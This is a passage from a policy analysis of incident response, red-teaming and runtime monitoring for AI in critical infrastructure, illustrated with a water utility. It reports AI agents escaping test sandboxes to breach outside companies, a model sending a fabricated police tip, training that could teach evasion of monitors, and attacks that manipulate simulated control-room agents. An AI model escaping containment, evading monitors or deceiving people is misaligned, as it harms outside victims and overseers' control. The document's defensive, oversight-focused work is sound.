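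**Detect.** Under practice 3, the developer defines what each agent may do and where, then monitors the model, the *harness* (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host computer and the network. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the agent's actions, outputs and written reasoning among the things to monitor. Developers should also plant canaries, which are decoys such as a false password that no legitimate task requires. Any use of a canary shows that an agent has gone outside its bounds.

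Practice 4 is to test and protect the monitors. Developers should red-team them and give agents no access to the monitoring process or its logs. They should also treat whatever a monitor reads as a possible attack, because a monitor is often another language model, and a sentence in its input can mislead it.

**Respond.** Under Practice 5, developers should preserve, as far as an investigation requires, the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in training, the test environment and tamper-resistant logs. The logs should include actions that the system rejected, since a failed attempt may be the first sign of what an agent was trying to do. People should verify the main facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the same faults.

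Practice 6 is to stop the activity. The developer's systems automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones while staff check whether those were involved. The developer then revokes any credentials the agents obtained, rebuilds compromised environments and closes hidden channels. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should cover cases where a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. Stopping everything is usually safe in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but a plant would first need another way to control its pumps.

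Practice 7, which covers recovery, is to verify and strengthen containment before any agent restarts. Developers rebuild from versions they know are sound, and patch or report the weaknesses the agent exploited. They then check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work, for example by replaying the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have detected it. They also document the decision to restart and the risk they accepted.

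For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, for example, the model could learn to evade the monitor instead of obeying the rule.

Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, including those whose systems an agent only passed through to reach another target. The developer should give their responders a timeline and transcripts. Under practice 9, the developer meets any legal duty to report, then voluntarily tells the NIST and NSA centres about control incidents and near-misses. National Law Review notes that these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authority and why, not just on which systems it compromised. Practice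 10 is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. "Feasible" is open to interpretation, so an 84-day wait might or might not qualify.

All ten practices are voluntary guidance. National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and expects the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Lawyers made a similar forecast about NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, and it is too early to test either forecast.

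### What operators and victims get

The Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the practices leave victims exposed. The executive estimates that about half of the incidents developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga, a security vendor, has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the guidance supports parts of it.

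One problem is that the guidance excludes adversaries. An agent in a plant reads notes and emails that other people wrote, so a hidden instruction in one of them is among the likelier reasons it would go wrong. General cybersecurity guidance covers attacks, but the utility would have to combine the two sets of guidance for events that look the same on the control-room screen.

The executive also objects that the four monitoring layers omit identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. If the agent changes a set-point, the controller's own log can show which account made the change, and the agent does not write that log. Under Practice 6, a developer likewise revokes only the credentials it controls, so the utility would have to find and cancel the rest.

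Late notice makes a breach harder to investigate because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, according to TechRadar. A victim that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days to save its earliest evidence. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, and by then logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted. Operators can solve part of this problem now by keeping logs for longer.

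Defenders of the guidance can reply that, in the agencies' words, it "may also apply to deployers". The executive quotes this sentence but later treats developers and evaluators as the only audience. The definition of a control incident also includes events during use, and one example is an agent that moves physical equipment. Developers are also supposed to notify victims and accept their reports.

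The water utility could adopt many of the document's practices. It can limit the agent's access, write down its bounds, rehearse a failure and refuse to restart the agent until someone has checked the controls. It cannot preserve the model's weights or retrain the model safely, and it may not be able to see the agent's reasoning unless its vendor supplies the records. The agencies don't separate the practices an operator can adopt from those it can't, so each operator has to do this alone. CISA's announcement, as The Vanguard USA quotes it, stresses "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", which does not describe an agent that a utility buys. The reply therefore shows that the guidance does not exclude operators, but not that it gives them enough to work with.

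In its November report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants asked for clearer contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties. They also warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate section of its general incident-response guidelines for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Such a section could cover the chlorine model's drift.

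SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, has also begun to ask operators, in a readiness questionnaire, whether their incident plans cover a vendor's internal test that breaches the operator's systems. Few plans written before July 2026 would have covered this.

### Faults that developers cannot fix

A developer-first approach does little for the predictive models that work closest to the machinery. A specialist vendor trained the chlorine model, for example, and perfect containment at OpenAI or Anthropic would not help it work properly when the river floods. Developers also do not know which chlorine doses are dangerous at a particular plant, so the plant's operators have to decide the limits on an agent's set-points.

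Fixing a model at the source also carries a risk, because a fault in the update can reach every customer at once. Sectors differ in how much checking a change needs. A developer's ability to fix a model everywhere is therefore most useful to infrastructure when operators can delay the update, or at least keep the old version while they check the new one.

### The White House accord and a proposed AI sector

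President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

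These terms deal with how each company governs itself, so a water utility would benefit only indirectly. The auditor could be the most useful part. No utility can inspect OpenAI, but the utility's vendor could ask for an audit report before building on a model, much as companies already ask cloud providers for security audits. The audit's usefulness would depend on what the auditor examines and whether customers may read the findings.

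Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that warned of attacks spreading through the AI supply chain, wants the government to go further and designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. This would bring developers into a system that now mostly treats them as suppliers. A designated sector gets a lead federal agency and usually a council through which companies and officials plan for emergencies. Under this proposal, CISA would be the lead agency for cybersecurity. Designation could also give the electricity and water sectors a known contact when an AI agent misbehaves.

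Designating AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, which is still only a proposal, might change less in practice than it sounds. Information technology is already one of the sixteen US sectors, with CISA as its lead agency, and many AI companies arguably belong to it. Designation also doesn't by itself oblige a company to test a model or notify a victim.

### What developers have signed and what they have done

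The accord is a promise about future conduct. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which was also largely a promise. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides that covers the forum's work, describes such sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, a list that does not include infrastructure operators.

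OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is some evidence of what developers do after a failure. OpenAI published a technical report and paused part of its training for two weeks, and METR published an independent account. These steps resemble several of the ten practices and came before the agencies had published any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, according to TechRadar. The Mitiga executive thinks the true number is over 80, based on a personal tally.

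Developers have a worse record on speed. Besides the delays over Medicare and Gemini, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. These intervals all come from the same opinion article, which attributes the Philadelphia figure to Anthropic. If they are right, developers will sometimes publish an embarrassing account, but they have not shown that they can notice a runaway agent quickly or warn its victims in time.

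Operators cannot tell from counts of disclosed incidents which developer controls its agents best, because a company that monitors closely will find more failures to disclose. An outside auditor could instead plant test violations in a developer's systems and time how long its staff take to find them and alert the supposed victim. Operators could compare those times across developers before buying.

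## Can sectors share a red-teaming method?

Sectors can share the steps of a red-team exercise and a format for reporting what the testers find. Sharing a list of attacks or a pass mark is much harder, because the harms differ between a water plant and a bank, and a defence that protects one AI model may not protect another. People also use "red-teaming" for three different activities, so a vendor and a utility can agree to a test but each expect a different kind.

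### Three activities with one name

In the narrowest kind of red-teaming, testers try to make an AI model produce bad outputs. They might send the agent's language model misleading messages, or feed the chlorine model altered readings and see whether the dose it recommends becomes unsafe. For example, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trained an AI controller on a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points, then made small, calculated changes to the data the controller received. A developer or vendor can run such tests without a plant.

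Testing the whole plant with the AI in it shows whether a bad output would hurt anyone. If the model outputs ten times the right dose and the pump controller blocks it, the model has failed but the water is still safe. A smaller error could do more damage if the alarm depends on the same faulty sensor as the model. The test therefore has to include the controllers, the alarms and the staff.

In the third activity, an AI system plays the attacker against the plant's ordinary defences. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilds known attacks from written descriptions so that defenders can check whether their fixes work. On a model water treatment plant, the agent reconstructed an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours instead of the usual weeks. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend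 critical infrastructure*, the time saving is the laboratory's own estimate, and the agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

Newer models need less guidance. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, gave AI models only the address ranges of a mock factory with real controllers. The models met all eight of its attack objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, so the results are not evidence about AI deployed in plants. A utility that paid for such a test would learn about its passwords, but not whether its own AI agent stays within its chlorine limits.

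### An exercise at the water utility

The utility needs the second activity most, with some of the first. Its exercise could have six steps.

1. **Scope.** The utility lists what the testers may attack: a copy of the agent, the tools and notes the agent uses, the chlorine model and its data. It excludes the live plant and the AI company's servers, which it has no right to test. It also names a person who can stop the exercise.

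2. **Unacceptable outcomes.** Water engineers write these down before anyone runs a trial. They might include simulated water leaving the plant with less than 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, a set-point outside the agent's limits, a hidden alarm, or staff needing more than five minutes to take back control. The testers can read each of these from the simulator or a clock, so they don't have to argue about whether a reply "sounds unsafe".

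3. **Test environment.** The utility connects the agent to a spare controller and a simulated river, tank and pump. It replaces every real password with a false one and cuts any route to the live plant.

4. **Trials.** The testers run ordinary days, storms and broken sensors as well as deliberate attacks. They repeat each trial because a language model can answer the same prompt differently, and they adapt their attacks to the agent's replies. Some trials contain no attack or fault, to show how often the defences block sound work.

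5. **Findings.** For each failure, the testers record what happened, which control stopped it, how long staff took to notice, and whether the utility, a vendor or the AI company has to fix it. They also record attempts that the controller blocked.

6. **Retest.** After a fix, the testers repeat the failed trial with new variations, then the rest of the set, because a change that closes one weakness can open another. They do this again when a vendor updates the model.

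A bank or a railway could follow the same six steps. Each would need its own specialists for the second and third steps, because a tester who knows language models well may not know how quickly a train can stop or which payments a bank can reverse.

### Experiments with AI in simulated plants

In the most detailed recent experiment, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five AI agents ran the control room of a simulated nuclear plant in roles such as senior reactor operator and safety adviser. An attacking AI sent them messages over up to ten turns, posing, for instance, as a manager or a supplier. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so no other language model had to judge the result.

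The researchers recorded 149 attack sessions and replayed them against four models, each of which filled all five roles in turn. Depending on the model, 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions ended with the loss of a safety function. With so few sessions, the 95% interval is about 5% to 14% for the best model and 8% to 18% for the worst, so the test can't establish which model is safest. The models also failed on different attacks. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four.

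Lee and colleagues also had the attacker generate new messages for two of the models. GPT-5.4 mini then failed in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%, compared with 11.4% and 8.7% in the replay of recorded attacks. The two sets of sessions also differed in other ways, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a utility that chose between these models using a shared list of recorded attacks could have picked Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed more often against new ones.

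Defences also gave inconsistent results. In normal plant conditions with ten guardrails switched on, adding the AI safety adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's failures from 20.8% to 1.4%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the same role, failures rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. With 72 sessions in each setting, that rise could be due to chance, but the contrast between the models would be hard to explain by chance. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests that falsely claimed authority, whereas the GPT adviser vetoed them. A vendor therefore can't test a guardrail with one model and promise the same protection with another.

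These results come from a text simulation, not a simulation of reactor physics, and none of the four AI models is among the strongest of late 2026. The results are therefore better evidence about how to test than about how often an AI control room would fail.

The chlorine model would need a different kind of test. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors to recognise normal operation, using data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working plant built for research. They then added readings from attacks to the supposedly normal training data, which could happen by accident if archived data were mislabelled.

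Ozbek and colleagues scored the detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The detector with the best score on clean data fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 when the added readings equalled 1% of the training data. Four simpler detectors never lost more than 0.068, but one of them missed about 42% of attack readings even after clean training, so a stable score doesn't show that a detector works well. The study used a single dataset, and a different plant might rank the detectors differently. But a red team that examined only the finished detector, using clean data, would have missed its weakness to added training readings.

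### Testbeds and their distance from real plants

The energy sector has the most places to run such tests. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory can use a full-scale test grid that carries up to 138,000 volts, according to *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025). The laboratory's TAIGR initiative is meant to give utilities and vendors a voluntary test method that outside experts have checked. At its first workshop, many vendors admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI tools they were eager to sell.

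Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has built two testbeds with the US Department of Energy. Utilities and vendors can use the first, Mjölnir, to upload a model, run attacks on it and compare it with alternatives, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The second, Stormbreaker, is for language models and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that a fixed set of questions isn't enough because only the model changes between tests, while the instructions, tools and surroundings stay the same. Stormbreaker's users can change one of these at a time, or make a scenario harder until the model fails.

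That second method would suit the water utility. Its engineers could make the simulated river muddier in stages to find the point where the chlorine model's advice becomes unsafe. They could put that limit in the operating manual, which would be more useful to them than a passing result. The department has announced both testbeds but hasn't published results for any model, so it's too early to say how well the testbeds predict failures in service.

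Even a good simulator leaves things out. Engineers quoted by Sandia Lab News found that simulations of a grid controller captured the physical dynamics but missed communication problems, such as messages that arrive late. They learned how the controller handled these problems only when they connected it to real equipment. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of AI for grid control, likewise calls the gap between the field's standard test cases and real grids a significant challenge.

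Researchers can narrow the gap by combining real controllers with a simulated process, as in *PLCBench* (2026), a test framework for AI agents that attack industrial controllers. This is slower and costs more than using software alone. A small utility will probably need to use a regional testbed or its vendor's. It should then ask how the test plant differs from its own, because a difference such as a pump that responds two minutes later could affect the result more than any command the red team enters.

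### What CISA's red teams already do

Red-teaming of infrastructure is routine in ordinary cybersecurity. CISA (2024) described an exercise in which its team reached an operator screen for operational technology (OT) at an infrastructure organisation. In August 2026 the agency published something more useful, a comparison of two assessments it had run at the same time. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) states that both organisations had asked for the test and that each received a detailed report afterwards.

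CISA's red team used nearly identical methods on a government services organisation and a water utility, and eventually gained full control of both business networks. The government organisation never noticed. Its analysts had thousands of false alarms to deal with and no written procedure for escalating a suspicion (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). The red team read the analysts' emails to check that nobody had spotted the intrusion.

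The water utility isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) by WaterISAC, the body through which US water utilities exchange warnings and incident data. CISA's team had to continue from an "assumed breach", which treats the first break-in as successful. The team later found a path towards the control network, but the utility blocked the attempt.

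This is decent evidence that one method can work in two sectors, though two organisations are a small sample. The times are also easy to compare across sectors. The water utility and a hospital could each measure how long their staff take to stop an agent that has exceeded its limits. Twenty minutes was quick for this exercise, but the AI model in Booz Allen's test reached the control zone in less time.

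CISA's exercise also shows how far a test on a live site can reasonably go. The team attacked working business networks and looked for a way into OT, but it didn't need to change a chlorine dose to demonstrate the risk. An AI exercise could use the same limit, testing the agent's accounts and connections on the live site and using a simulated plant for any action that would move a valve or other physical equipment.

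### Threat-led testing of European banks

European banks have the best model of a shared method. The European Central Bank and national central banks published TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common framework for *threat-led* tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular bank. Specialists first study who might attack the bank and how. A red team then uses those methods against the bank's live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. Afterwards, the red team and the bank's defenders review the test together, and the bank plans its repairs.

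TIBER-EU left each country to decide whether to adopt it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for financial firms that authorities select. Authorities base the selection mainly on how much damage a firm's failure would do and how exposed the firm is. The selected firms are mostly large banks, payment firms, exchanges and insurers. They must run a test at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval for a particular firm. The detailed rules require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must use outside testers, and other firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test.

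At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the rules, and authorities in other EU countries recognise it. A bank with branches in ten countries can therefore avoid ten separate tests. The attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure, and the test has no pass mark. Regulators can agree more easily on whether a bank ran a proper test than on how many weaknesses are tolerable.

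| Part of the bank test | Use for AI in a water plant |
|---|---|
| An authority approves the scope | Works only if a regulator has the power and the staff |
| Scenarios imitate likely attackers | Works for attacks, but storms, sensor faults and drift need their own scenarios |
| Testers attack live systems | Suits business networks; the physical process needs a copy |
| Defenders get no warning | Suits a simulator; at a live site, whoever is responsible for safety must know |
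| A test at least every three years | Too slow for a model that its vendor updates every month |
| Joint review and repair plan | Works with little change |
| Other authorities recognise the test | Works for the method, but each plant still needs its own trials |

DORA also lets several banks take part in a pooled test of a technology supplier if testing it through one bank might disrupt the supplier's other customers. Forty water utilities that use the same AI agent could similarly pay together for one thorough test of the agent and its language model. Each utility would then test its own limits, sensors and fallback. The pooled result would cover only the combination of model and guardrails that was tested, since the nuclear experiment suggests that changing the model can undo the protection.

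DORA's legal framework would be harder to copy. Financial supervisors could demand documents and order repairs before the test became compulsory, and large banks can pay for months of expert work. Small US water systems have neither the money nor a regulator with those powers. They could use TIBER-EU's method voluntarily, preferably through a regional body, but nobody would have to recognise the result.

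### Sharing findings without publishing an attack

Someone could use a good red-team report to harm a plant, so the plant's owner has reason to keep it secret. The owner also has a financial reason not to share it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory points out that rebuilding a complex attack by hand can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a company that has spent that much has little incentive to give others the details. But if every utility keeps its findings to itself, each may pay to discover the same fault in the same AI agent.

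CISA gives the tested organisation a full report and publishes the lessons without naming it. A common vocabulary could help utilities do the same for AI. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published the previous version as *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST says the November 2026 draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents so that people can refer to a particular entry.

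The water utility could report, for example, that an outsider with no knowledge of the model had influenced the agent through a document, and that the controller had rejected the resulting set-point. Other utilities would then know what to test without seeing the text that influenced the agent. The vendor, which has to fix the fault, would get the full record in confidence.

The taxonomy covers only attacks, so the utilities would need a second vocabulary for storms, worn sensors and changes in the water source. They would also have to publish which outcomes they consider unacceptable along with the results, because a "pass" offers little reassurance to someone who doesn't know what it required. The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) makes this point about the US government's voluntary tests of AI hacking ability, whose methods officials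 had not disclosed.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the utility's agent completes 300 trials without a failure. The formula for aircraft and bank payments applies here too. After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. At that rate, an agent that does 50 tasks a day would fail about every other day. To show that it fails no more than about once a year, the testers would need roughly 55,000 trials without a failure. These would take 38 days in software, at a minute each. A rig with real pumps would resemble the plant more closely, but at an hour per trial, the same number would take more than six years.

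One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the vendor then fixed the agent, the count of trials would restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

*SiLR* (2026) tested 60 attacks on AI agents that controlled simulated energy systems, and none succeeded. The 95% interval for the success rate was 0 to 6%, so a true rate of one in twenty would still be consistent with the result. Even that range is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent trials and the 60 attacks were repeats of four kinds of attack in three scenarios. A utility learns less from twenty attempts at one scenario than from one attempt at each of twenty scenarios. The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but attackers have every reason to try something different.

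The same researchers used a better method for part of the problem. They listed every action that would be physically unsafe in their simulations, 558 in one and 11,311 in another, and tried them all against five versions of the gate that decides which actions to allow. Because they tested the whole list, they could not miss a rare case in it.

The water utility could do this in an afternoon. If its controller accepts chlorine set-points from 0 to 10 milligrams per litre in steps of 0.1, there are only 101 values to try. Engineers could confirm that the controller rejects every value outside the limits, whatever the agent outputs. This wouldn't catch a harmful series of permitted changes, or limits that are wrong in a storm, but it would protect better against an extreme set-point than testing the agent with thousands of prompts.

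### Keeping the test contained

AI red-teaming can itself cause harm. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' working systems, The Space Lab reported. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the target is supposed to be fictional. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

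Google's Gemini also breached three companies, and Meta is among the developers that have disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents. These developers have far more experience testing AI than a water utility does.

Anthropic's three cases amount to about one in 47,000 runs. If they were spread evenly, someone who checked 300 runs at random would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one. If a test team sees no such case in a few hundred runs, it still can't conclude that its containment works. It has to check the barriers by trying to reach the internet and the live plant from inside the test environment before the agent starts.

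Physical separation is the safest barrier. Lee and colleagues ran their simulated control room with no internet connection, and Booz Allen's models needed a person's approval before anything moved. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting several vulnerabilities, one of them previously unknown, so software restrictions alone may not contain a model.

The utility can't fully disconnect its agent, though, because the language model runs on the AI company's servers. It could use a smaller model on its own computers, but then it would be testing a different agent. A practical compromise is a gateway that allows traffic only to the AI company's service, with a person watching it and a switch that cuts the connection. The test copy of the agent should hold no password that works outside the test, so it couldn't log in to the real plant even if it escaped.

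## Can sectors share a standard for runtime monitoring?

The water utility has to monitor its AI in service as well as red-team it, because after the test the river changes, sensors age and vendors send updates. A water plant and a bank could keep similar records and test their monitors in the same way. But when a monitor should intervene, and how much time it has to do so, depend on the process.

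### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the obstacles to monitoring but does not propose a standard. NIST published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and they reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring.

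| Category | What it measures | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the chlorine model's dose still give the right chlorine level? |
| Operational | Whether the supporting infrastructure gives steady service | Do sensor readings reach the model on time? |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Do night staff check the agent's proposals or accept them all? |
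| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Has someone hidden an instruction in a maintenance note? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Does the utility keep the records its regulator requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects, including on "human flourishing" | Has one model fault affected the water in many towns? |

None of the six categories is functional safety, so a plant engineer would have to put whether the water is safe to drink under functionality, along with whether the model's screen loads properly.

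Participants told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted guidelines and often did not know what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly. They had no agreed baselines, and no agreed thresholds for when a system had moved too far from a baseline. Rao and colleagues also list drift, logs scattered across many machines, the cost of monitoring and a shortage of qualified staff as barriers. Companies have little incentive to report incidents. Participants disagreed about who should do the monitoring, and one asked who could act if a monitor found something.

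The report is better evidence of what AI specialists find difficult than of what plants need. It concentrates on generative AI, and about 84 of the 157 participants at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, though they could choose several roles. The Department of Homeland Security took part, but the report's list of eight federal bodies does not include the Departments of Energy and Transportation or the EPA. NIST asked for comments in its announcement, *New Report*, while it considered how best to support monitoring.

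### Detecting drift

To detect drift, an engineer can compare the data a model receives now with the data it learned from. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The engineer sorts the baseline readings into bins, works out the share of readings in each, and does the same for recent readings. If bᵢ is the baseline share in bin i and lᵢ is the live share, then:

PSI = Σ (lᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(lᵢ / bᵢ)

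A bin adds nothing if its share stays the same and a positive amount if its share rises or falls, so changes in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

Suppose the utility sorts last year's readings of how muddy the river was into four bins, each with 25% of the readings. This month the shares, from muddiest to clearest, are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The four terms are about 0.071, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.137, which add up to 0.23.

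Banks use the index to check credit-scoring models. Many analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, while others set the upper threshold at 0.2. Neither upper threshold relates to chlorine, and the utility's value of 0.23 would raise an alarm only at the lower one.

The number of bins and readings also affects the result. Even if nothing has changed, the index averages about (B − 1)/n for B bins and n independent live readings, assuming a much larger baseline. With four bins and a month of readings taken every fifteen minutes, that average is about 0.001. With ten bins and one day of 96 readings, it is about 0.09, close to the threshold for a real shift. River readings taken fifteen minutes apart are also correlated, so the true noise would be higher.

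A high index shows that the inputs have changed, but the output may still be right. For example, the chlorine model may handle muddy water well if the vendor included plenty of it in the training data. The model can also be wrong while the index stays at zero. Chlorine solution weakens in storage, so the same river may need a larger dose than the model recommends. If engineers calculate the index for each sensor separately, it can also miss a new combination of conditions, such as water that is both cold and muddy.

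Comparing the model's advice with what happened is better, but many operators cannot do this quickly. Rao and colleagues found that correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in service. The water utility can make the comparison because a downstream analyser can measure the chlorine soon after each dose. An engineer who replaces a bearing on a model's advice may never find out whether the old one would have failed. A common standard could at least require operators to state how they learn the right answer and how long it takes.

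### Taking control before it is too late

Drift detection may need days of data, which is too slow when a process is already going out of control. *Runtime assurance* takes control from the AI before the process can no longer be recovered. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that watches the process and the primary controller's commands, and a backup that changes or replaces those commands when safety requires it.

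The primary controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Such a system has to act while the aircraft or plant is still within its limits. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. The monitor must therefore check whether the backup can still keep the aircraft or plant within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now.

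Suppose an AI system controls a tank that must never be more than 95% full. The level can rise by 2 percentage points a minute, and the backup needs six minutes to close a valve and stop the rise. The tank gains 12 points in that time, so the switch must come by 83%. In general:

switching level = limit − (rate of rise × takeover time)

At 90% the tank would look safe on the control-room screen, but the backup could no longer prevent it from overflowing.

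If a storm doubles the rate of rise, the system must switch to the backup by 71%. The utility could use 71% all year, but on dry days it would take control from the AI earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this problem by calculating, while the system runs, the region from which the backup can recover under current conditions. The tank's switching point would then depend on the measured inflow, so a faulty flow meter could make the switch come too late.

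Engineers call a common version of this design the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs an advanced controller with a simple, verifiable one, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. It also suits AI because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again each time they change the advanced controller. A vendor could therefore update its model every month without reopening the safety case.

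The protection works only if its assumptions hold. If the tank's valve clogs and takes nine minutes to close instead of six, a switch at 83% comes too late. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

Backups can also interfere with each other. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of AI that runs telecoms networks, notes that safety becomes much harder to establish when several controllers act independently. At the water utility, the chlorine backup might add a fixed amount each hour while the pump backup raises the flow by half. Each would be reasonable on its own, but together they would cut the chlorine concentration by a third.

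Duplicating the monitor would not help much if both copies had the same flaw. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about components that learn from data, and favours backups that use different methods or sensors. For example, the utility might pair an electronic level sensor with a mechanical float.

### Standards for runtime assurance

Aviation already has a standard for this design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, divides the system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Its appendices include a worked example of timing requirements. Engineers use the standard to derive requirements for their own aircraft, and ASTM states that it does not suit every use. The unverified part can be a commercial product whose source code the buyer cannot see, as is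 usually the case for the water utility.

General industrial standards are less developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes how conventional safety functions can protect equipment that AI controls. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are now preparing a more detailed series. The comment period on a draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

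*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the design to systems that contain language models. These models would assist with control but not exercise it directly, and the system would have a verified backup. An AI component would also report "unknown" when conditions fall outside its assumptions. That status could mean the same thing in every sector, even though the conditions that trigger it would differ. The paper is a research agenda and does not show that the arrangement works in a plant.

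### Recording and limiting an agent's actions

The utility needs to log its agent's actions and block prohibited ones. ISO and IEC are drafting a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German electrical engineering association, the draft calls for log entries during routine operation, automated checks and human intervention. When something fails, the log should show how serious the error was and what the system did next, such as retrying or switching to a fallback.

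European standards bodies are writing a related standard to support the AI Act's logging duty. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text was a final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, but neither was finished.

The international draft offers a sample data structure but does not impose one. Two vendors could therefore follow it and still produce logs that a computer cannot combine, because one records doses in milligrams per litre and the other in kilograms per hour. A stricter shared format for set-point changes could require these fields:

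- the time, the agent's identity and the version of its model
- the value the agent requested and the value the controller accepted
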